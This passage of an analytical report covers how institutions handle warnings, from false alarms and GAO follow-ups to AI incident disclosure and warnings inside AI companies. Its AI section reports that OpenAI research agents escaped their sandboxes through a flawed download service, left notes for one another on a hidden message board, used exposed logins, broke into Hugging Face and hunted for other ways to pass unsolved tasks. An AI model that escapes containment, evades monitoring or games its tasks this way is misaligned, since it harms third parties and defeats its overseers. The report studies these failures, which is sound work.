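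Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to err on the side of overreaction. Sencer is hardly neutral, since the new health secretary dismissed him in February 1977. But Hansen and Tickner, who classify the campaign as a false alarm, also think it was not obviously a mistake, even in hindsight. The campaign was also open to revision, because the CDC had set up a system to look for side effects, and officials ended it when side effects were found.

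The government did ignore one sound warning. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. The Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem." Later that year the manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine unless the government covered them against claims. The government gave in, but the dispute made people suspect the vaccine was unsafe. People later filed more than 4,100 lawsuits.

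### How many alarms are false?

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments act against dangers that turn out not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction to an environmental or health risk.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which starts at 67%, that the risk was not there. They looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then for national reviews and finally for individual studies, and found only four cases that qualified.

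| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

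The other three false alarms were American. Regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats, by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. They were slow to allow companies to treat food with radiation. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it wrongly expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again.

The study shows that people often apply the label "false alarm" carelessly. The 88 cases include ozone depletion, which a 1994 book presented as an overreaction six years after scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

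But the total of four depends heavily on how the study treats uncertain cases. In 64 of the cases, the verdict was real, uncertain or false, and 32 of those were uncertain. The share of false alarms among the 64 is 6% if all the uncertain risks are real and 56% if none are. The total also leaves out wrong warnings that only the public heeded, because the study requires that a government acted. After a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

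Critics have also accused the study of favouring precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied to an earlier version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that it labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. A study that requires strong evidence to call something safe but only weak evidence to call it dangerous will find few false alarms, however many there are. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that there would still be few genuine false alarms.

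Unneeded rules are also harder to detect than missed dangers, because missed dangers make people sick. Once a government bans a chemical, people are no longer exposed to it and scientists have less reason to study it. Nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a medicine that a company decided not to develop. Saccharin stayed on sale, and researchers tested it more than almost any other substance, yet they took a long time to show that its warning label was unnecessary.

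Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, because they examined a list of critics' examples, not a sample of regulations, and did not count misses in the same way. They also counted only the false warnings that institutions acted on. An institution that ignores most warnings will rarely act on a false one, even if most of the warnings it receives are false.

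### When warning shots lead to treaties

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international relations, has analysed when warning shots led to international agreements. It concludes that they are more likely to do so when five conditions are already in place:

- an existing institution can bring countries together and draft an agreement
- the cause of the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
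- countries' interests are aligned
- a solution is ready

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 fits these conditions well. It spread radioactive material across Europe, and Swedish workers detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted to an accident. Within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft them quickly because it had the experts and the Soviet Union was already a member.

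Three Mile Island prompted the American nuclear industry to set up an organisation to inspect plants and compare their safety records, although the accident harmed no other country and led to no treaty. After Chernobyl, that organisation became the model for a worldwide association. COVID-19 led to a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part.

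The fourth main case is ozone. The Option Space says that nearly everything needed for action was in place when scientists discovered the ozone hole, including profitable substitutes from DuPont. Benedick describes a much less favourable situation, as do Maxwell and Briscoe. This table summarises their accounts.

| Condition | Position during the Montreal negotiations |
|---|---|
| Existing institution | In place: the UN Environment Programme had been working on an agreement since 1981 |
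| Clear cause | Missing: scientists had not yet established what caused the hole |
| Cross-border harm | Predicted, but not yet measured over populated regions |
| Aligned interests | Partly in place: American industry accepted controls, while European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted them |
| Ready solution | Partly in place: chemists had identified substitutes, but industry expected to need about five years to develop them |

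Only the institution was clearly in place. DuPont had shelved its work on substitutes because customers would not pay for them, and Benedick says the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. The treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes, so the ready solution was partly a result of the treaty as well as a condition for it.

Whether the cause was clear also does not explain which of the four cases led to an international agreement. Investigators knew what had happened at Three Mile Island, but no treaty followed. Governments reached agreements on ozone and pandemics while the cause of the ozone hole and the origin of COVID-19 were in dispute. The Option Space predicts that the cause of an AI incident is likely to be unclear, because a failure could stem from the model, a company's decisions about how to use it or deliberate misuse. The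 ozone treaty suggests that doubt about the cause need not prevent a first agreement, particularly if governments can tighten it later.

Cross-border harm matches the outcome in all four cases if we count predicted harm, but this could easily be chance. If none of the five conditions mattered and a coin toss had decided whether each was present in each case, there would still be a 28% chance that at least one condition matched all four outcomes. Cross-border harm is also not sufficient for a new binding agreement, since the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to none.

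The Option Space describes its list as a rough map, not a predictive model. The list is a selection of well-documented cases that writers on AI governance often mention. AI Impacts also includes Three Mile Island and Chernobyl in its catalogue of warning signs, so agreement between the two lists would add little new evidence.

### What separates these cases from the ignored warnings

Most of the five conditions also do not explain why officials ignored the warnings about asbestos, the 737 MAX, Silicon Valley Bank and the three automated systems. In most of those cases, institutions with the power to act already existed. The cause was often clear enough, and someone could have taken an easy next step.

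Incentives better explain which warnings were heeded. An organisation that repaired its software before 2000 protected itself, and DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. Turner Brothers, the Post Office, the Australian government and the Dutch tax office would all have lost money by accepting the warnings. This explanation works less well for Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had no comparable financial reason to delay.

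Those supervisors also had no deadline, so they could keep postponing the next step. With the year 2000 problem and swine flu, officials knew roughly when the harm would arrive if the warning was right. A deadline can hurry people into good or bad decisions, and in 1976 it made storing the vaccine seem too slow.

These comparisons rest on only nine famous cases, the three in this section and six warnings that were ignored. A fairer test of the role of incentives would take every warning a regulator received in a given year and record who would have to pay for acting on it before looking at what the regulator did.

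## Counting what happens after watchdogs report

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, follows up on its recommendations at least once a year, whether or not anything later goes wrong. Its records therefore avoid the main problem with famous cases, which people choose because of how they ended. By the end of fiscal year 2025, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, against a target of 80%, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

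Until then GAO had given agencies four years. The four-year rate was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. Counting back, the 70% for 2024 and the 77% for 2025 both cover the recommendations of fiscal year 2020, the first after four years and the second after five. The rise shows that agencies kept working on old recommendations, but not whether they have become quicker with newer ones. GAO says it added the extra year because government problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies.

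There is no comparable figure for AI. GAO (2026) reported in November that agencies had acted on its recommendations to improve their oversight of AI, but did not say how many agencies had done so or how many recommendations were still open.

### What "implemented" leaves out

GAO counts a recommendation as implemented when an agency has taken the recommended action, whether or not that solves the problem. In September 2020, GAO recommended that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, tell grant recipients where to report suspected fraud. FEMA added this information to its guide in January 2025, too late for the four-year count but in time for the five-year one. Neither count measures whether anyone has reported more fraud as a result.

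In 2021 GAO also told the Small Business Administration to improve its checks on pandemic loans. The agency began comparing applications with tax records, and GAO found in July 2025 that the agency had saved $16.6 billion by turning down ineligible or fraudulent ones. This figure is an estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, but it is closer to a measured result than the FEMA one, which was a document.

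The rate also leaves out slow successes. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for student loan call centres. The Department of Education set them in October 2024, so the recommendation is recorded as a failure in a five-year count.

Easy recommendations raise the implementation rate. Suppose a watchdog makes 10 hard recommendations, of which agencies carry out 2, and 10 easy ones, of which they carry out 9, for a rate of 55%. If the watchdog makes 50 easy recommendations and agencies carry out 45, the rate rises to 78%, although agencies still carry out only 2 of the hard ones. GAO uses the implementation rate to judge its own performance, so it has some incentive to recommend what agencies will readily do.

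GAO partly guards against this by marking some recommendations as priorities, such as those that could save large sums or improve major decisions. NASA had an overall implementation rate of 72%, but between August 2025 and July 2026 it implemented none of its priority recommendations, according to a GAO letter that NASA Watch quotes. Four were still open. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, closed three of its eight in a year, though Legis1 reports that it also received six new ones. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate for priorities, but NASA's case shows that an agency can have a respectable overall rate while its most important recommendations remain open.

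A looser definition can produce the same headline figure. GAO also tracks the proposals it has made since 2011 for reducing duplication and saving money. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had addressed 77% of these 2,148 proposals "fully or partially", according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026). That figure includes 124 partial responses, and some of the proposals had been open for 15 years.

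GAO also makes recommendations to Congress. *Recommendations for Congress* (GAO, 2026) reports that 277 of these were open in February 2026, and that members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of them. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, as we would expect from Jones and Baumgartner's threshold model. The response rate for the open recommendations is therefore 37% if we count bills but zero if we count only laws.

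### Replies to coroners

Coroners in England and Wales investigate unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds a continuing risk to life must report it to someone who may be able to reduce it, and the recipient must by law reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

Many recipients apparently don't reply at all. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a King's College London project that collects the published reports and responses, found no response to 1,495 reports (28% of the total) and only partial responses to another 741 (14%), according to Patient Safety Learning. The true response rate may be somewhat higher, because the judiciary publishes most responses but not all. But the figures count late replies as responses, so the share that met the 56-day deadline must be lower than the share that replied.

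Response rates vary widely between organisations with the same duty to respond. Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS* (2024) found published responses to 67% of the reports sent to the South East Coast and Yorkshire ambulance services, but to only 35% of those sent to London's. The same office publishes the responses for all of them, so gaps in publication probably don't explain such a large difference. The recipients' habits or workloads are a more likely cause.

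Much less is known about what recipients do. A hospital could reply promptly without changing anything, because no official body monitors the replies or checks whether any action follows, and coroners cannot ask further questions or request progress reports.

Agencies also sometimes fix a problem without replying to the person who reported it, as GAO found in an undercover test of federal websites. Between September 2025 and February 2026, its auditors posed as members of the public and wrote to 23 agencies about features that disabled people could not use. By May, 14 agencies had fixed the fault but only four had replied, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026), so at least ten fixed it without replying. Counting replies would have badly underestimated how many of these agencies acted, though GAO cautions that its messages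 may not be typical of the feedback an agency receives.

Researchers could check a random sample of coroners' reports to estimate what share led to a real change. A sample of 100 would be enough to get within about ten percentage points.

### Fifty years to automatic train control

An average can obscure very long delays, and American railways have one of the longest. In 1969 two passenger trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates rail accidents, urged the use of automatic systems that would stop a train if its crew missed a signal, and it repeated that advice for decades.

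In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress passed a law requiring automatic control on the main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals. Congress set a deadline of 2015 and later extended it, and the railways finished the work in December 2020. Counting from 1970, the law took 38 years and the remedy took 50. Congress's quick action after the crash fits the accounts of Kingdon and Birkland, because the crash was a visible disaster and a proposal already existed.

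It is less clear whether the railways should have acted much sooner. The safety board has counted more than 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents that such a system could have prevented, or about six a year. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's regulator, estimated that the system would cost at least $9.5 billion over 20 years. If it prevented six deaths a year, each life saved would cost about $80 million, not counting the injuries and damage it would also prevent. That is far more than American regulators normally accept. The agency estimated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

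An implementation count would treat these 50 years as a long failure followed by a success. Under the cost-loss rule, much of the delay may have been reasonable, particularly when the technology was primitive, and the rushed law of 2008 may have been the worse decision. The case shows that a watchdog can be right about a danger and still recommend a fix that costs more than it is worth. A single famous case cannot show how often good advice waits for decades.

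### What voters reward, and what false alarms do

Elected officials may have little to gain from acting early. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. They did not detectably reward it for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

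Preparedness therefore benefits the country but not the official. An AI company has similar incentives when its products mainly endanger other people.

The main weakness is that the money was not assigned at random, so counties that received preparedness grants may have differed from the others in ways that also affected damage or votes. Preparedness budgets were also much smaller than relief budgets, so voters may have given them credit that was too small to detect. The $15 figure is an average, so the next dollar might not save as much.

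Officials who act early also risk raising false alarms, which may lead the public to stop listening. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three in four tornado warnings were false. They compared casualties from similar tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher.

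Simmons and Sutter adjusted for differences such as tornado strength but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms might have had more deaths for other reasons, such as weaker houses or tornadoes that were harder to see coming.

If the effect is real, the earlier example of the watchdog and 10,000 problems understates the harm of false alarms. In that example, acting on every warning from a single watchdog led to a total loss of 2,070. If the 990 false alarms led the institution to ignore a random quarter of all warnings, it would take fewer needless actions but miss 40 real dangers instead of 20, and the total loss would rise to about 2,800. That is still well below the 5,000 it would lose by never acting.

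How people respond to tornado warnings is only a rough guide to how officials respond to watchdogs. A family that hears a siren has minutes to decide, whereas a regulator can read the evidence behind a warning and learn which watchdogs are usually right. A regulator may also receive more warnings and ignore more of them.

### AI incidents in company filings

For AI, researchers have mostly counted what companies tell investors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must report important risks and events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

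| The most specific thing in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related legal case, without a clear account of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved, and in the other 194 it covered only one.

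Most of the seven incidents in the top two rows had led to large losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

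This is weaker evidence of neglect than it first seems. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and Chincholikar and Chawla rated the harm as limited in 215 of the 307 incidents. They stress that silence does not mean a company broke the law. But only 2 of the 42 severe incidents were among the seven, which is too few to tell whether severity makes disclosure more likely. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, although the result was similar without them.

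The search could also have missed some disclosures. To check, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures. But only 20 of those incidents came from the 278 with general language, so a miss rate of up to about 14% in that group is still plausible. Even at that rate, about 85% of the incidents would have gone unmentioned.

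The more serious limit is that filings don't reliably show whether a company fixed a fault. A company can correct a fault within a day and never tell investors, or describe it at length and leave it in place.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, looked at filings from both before and after an incident. They used AI models to sort incidents and passages in SEC filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

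The incidents seldom changed what companies disclosed. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously mentioned the type of risk involved, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them (9%). Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk in its filings before or afterwards. Alphabet can lose customers when its chatbot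 fails, but the Turkish sites bore most of the loss from the search changes.

The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. The share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if any mention of AI harm counts. The broadest measure is too loose, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as a warning about damage to the press.

Chincholikar and Chawla find that companies rarely report particular incidents, and so do Allmendinger and colleagues. These findings are not independent, because both rely partly on the AI Incident Database and both draw on the same kind of company report.

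Counting only mentions of AI risk can overstate progress. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning such risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the mentions were generic. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose actual incidents over the years they studied.

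### What incident databases can count

Incident databases can show that a type of harm has occurred and collect the public evidence about it. They are much less useful for measuring how often it occurs, because most of their entries begin with a news story. Faults that companies fix quietly and near misses that no journalist hears about never appear. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users report too few incidents themselves.

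The totals also depend on how people compile them. Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor that groups news reports. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the database's total at 1,140 incidents when the OECD was adding about 330 reports a month. At that pace, the OECD would add as many reports in three and a half months as the database had incidents. This gap reflects the difference in method and isn't evidence that the danger has changed.

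The OECD also includes hazards, which are much like near misses. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined its reports with two other databases, they had to check whether each report involved actual harm and whether an AI system had contributed to it, then remove duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, more than two thirds of them from the OECD's monitor.

Even a perfect list of incidents would not give a rate of harm. If incidents double while the use of AI triples, the average use has become safer. To calculate the rate, researchers also need to know how much people use each kind of system, which companies rarely publish. The count may also rise only because journalists have become more interested.

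It can also be hard to tell who should have responded. Of the 1,389 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla started with, 398 named no identifiable firm, only individuals or generic groups such as "scammers". In another 400, they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. More than half of the incidents therefore had no company whose response they could check.

The databases are weakest on what happened after an incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* is an entry on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It lists the industries affected, the type of harm and the task the system was performing. An AI-written summary adds that both companies have strengthened their safeguards. But the entry has no separate record of what they changed, when they changed it or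 whether anyone tested the result, so researchers could not use such entries to calculate how long responses took.

In December 2025 the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national US database where companies could report AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The United States already tracks aviation incidents and medical device failures. Reports from companies could reveal faults and near misses that never reach the press. The database would measure responses only if companies also reported what they had changed and someone later checked.

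## Warnings inside AI companies

Incident databases rarely record what a company knew before something went wrong. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is much better documented, because OpenAI published a 37-page report that August that includes what its staff had noticed in the weeks before the intrusion.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many of these sandboxes, the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. They got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service for downloading software, which was connected to the internet. They also used that service to leave notes for one another.

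Agents first reached the internet through the service on 26 May. That day, some agents also used exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users to create pages on the company's site. OpenAI found no link between this episode and the July intrusion. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission around the same time, but it is unclear whether the team noticed the use of the login details.

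| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents go online and exchange messages | An internal team | Apparently did not alert security leaders |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call responders, who trace the activity to a hacking test and find the message board | Advise that the test need not stop |
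| 5 and 6 July | The service has crashed under heavy agent activity | Incident responders, whose leaders do not know about the message board | Rebuild the service and block the flaws they have found |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | Nothing |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Security staff | Stop the test and investigate |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matches | Security staff and executives | Tell Hugging Face, and disclose publicly the next day |

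The internal team saw the message board in May and the on-call responders found it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know it existed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed this in a post that WIRED quotes. He said the working theory at the time was "wildly different" from what the company knows now. WIRED asked OpenAI why staff had not passed the information on, and a spokesperson replied only that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

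OpenAI also admits in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The appeal to hindsight is only partly fair. Nobody could have known in May that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but staff could see that the agents had already broken OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and communication.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders already had most of the important facts. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counts it among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. The responders may have thought that an agent probing a network was doing its assigned task, because the company was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

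A rough calculation suggests that a pause would have been worthwhile. The hacking tests stopped for about two days after the crash in July, so stopping them on 27 June would probably have caused a similar delay. After the intrusion, OpenAI halted all work on the model mainly responsible, and a month later it was still holding back other work. If the incident's only harm was a month's delay, a two-day pause was worthwhile as long as it removed at least a 7% chance of such an incident (2/30). Including the harm to Hugging Face would lower that threshold. But a pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing.

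The tests were paused in July after responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' message board, which the response team did not know about (Muncaster, 2026, in *OpenAI*). The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

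The responders had repaired the software without learning why the agents kept attacking it. The hacking test contained 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to pass, so blocking one route did little to stop them. The crash was the kind of near miss that Dillon and Tinsley studied, after which people feel safer than they should.

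Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its own agents were responsible, about a week after the break-in, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

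There may also have been a warning sign outside the company. Willison describes agents that began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the links on 2 June and started deleting them, but would have had little reason to think they were more than spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, which Willison presumes was because OpenAI had shut them down. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI dealt with agents misbehaving on the open internet five days before the on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

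### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, and two days later it stopped all training of the model behind most of the attack. It also delayed other training and the release of its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts argued the company's written rules may already have required a pause.

OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write down as they work. This monitoring had previously concentrated on agents that write code for its staff, not on research models. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. The most important change is that the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

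This rule would require responders to have a reason to continue the test, rather than a reason to stop it, as they apparently needed on 27 June. This is a sensible default when a pause delays work by only hours and an escape could do serious damage. The rule will be less effective if false alerts are frequent, because tired staff can comply with it by dismissing alerts quickly.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its investigators used hindsight to make their monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the system now in use has the same improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle something new. A warning one day earlier also would not have fixed the main problem,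 which was that staff had known about the message board for more than six weeks before the intrusion and had not told the people who could act.

OpenAI's planned escalation procedure would address that problem more directly. It will set out who can order a pause and which behaviours staff must report, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff saw both behaviours in May. OpenAI was still developing the list of behaviours when it described the procedure in August.

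By the four tests of an intelligent response, OpenAI did badly before 19 July. It acted too late and then treated the crash as a software fault. It did much better afterwards, disclosing its role within two days and accepting a costly delay to its own work. It is also training models to cheat less. It can still revise its response, because it is deciding case by case which work can restart and under what restrictions. But it took a break-in at another company to prompt these changes, although OpenAI had evidence of the underlying problem in May.

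### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages to OpenAI staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it, and the company banned the account.

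The Standard reports that an attack at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and injured 27, and that Van Rootselaar was the suspect. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI said the messages had not met its threshold for telling the police. News outlets give different versions of that threshold. The Decoder quotes a spokesperson as saying it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan with no date would meet the second version but not the first.

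A rule that requires imminent danger will exclude most early warnings. The attack came about eight months after the messages, so nobody could reasonably have called it imminent in June 2025. The cost-loss rule has no such requirement. A danger that is months away may be less certain, but it leaves time for a mild response, such as a conversation between the police and the family.

OpenAI had a serious reason to be cautious about involving the police. Many people write about violence without intending any, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who has done nothing wrong. If one in 1,000 users whose messages cause this much concern would otherwise attack people, and a police inquiry would prevent half of those attacks, the police would have to make 2,000 inquiries to prevent one attack. That might be acceptable if each inquiry were a phone call, but much less so if armed officers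 came to the door. To judge the decision properly, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what their owners did later.

Banning the account was proportionate, since it took almost no effort, but it dealt with a breach of OpenAI's terms of use and did little about the danger to other people. It also made the decision harder to revisit, because further evidence might have appeared in that account.

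OpenAI's conduct just after the shooting also drew criticism. British Columbia officials say the company met with them on 11 February without mentioning that it had flagged the account, and did not ask for a police contact until the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*.

By 26 February OpenAI had changed its policy, and it said that under the new policy it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised the federal government further steps. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reports. He had already asked for a single national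 standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities.

After both incidents, OpenAI announced that its new rules would have caught the case that prompted them. A company can always write such a rule after the fact, but catching the next case without also flagging thousands of harmless people or shutting down useful research is much harder. OpenAI did not show in either announcement how many false alarms the new rules produce.

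The two cases also call for different remedies. Clearer reporting lines might have helped before the Hugging Face intrusion, because the warning apparently never reached the leaders who needed it. They would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the warning reached management but did not meet the standard that managers applied.

### Staff who say their company is not careful enough

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have said that the problem goes beyond particular rules. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for its major releases, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that people need to look at culture as well as laws. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed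 down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and it called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

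Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers told METR and what the policies allowed. A company may have good reason to protect security details, even from an evaluator it works with. But the firings could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

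Fear could greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports a problem. Suppose five employees notice a problem and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, that figure falls to 41%. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

The complaints about commercial pressure concern the company in general, so they do not show that this pressure influenced the decision to continue the hacking test on 27 June. AI companies have also sometimes accepted losses for safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered a critic with a list of such decisions, including a delay to the company's Mythos model and strict filtering of biological content. The critic's list included Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".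 In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive. They are evidence that competition does not always outweigh safety, but because Amodei chose them himself, they cannot show how often it does.

By late November, concern had spread to more staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

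OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face intrusion strongly supports Anthropic's point, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of that attack.

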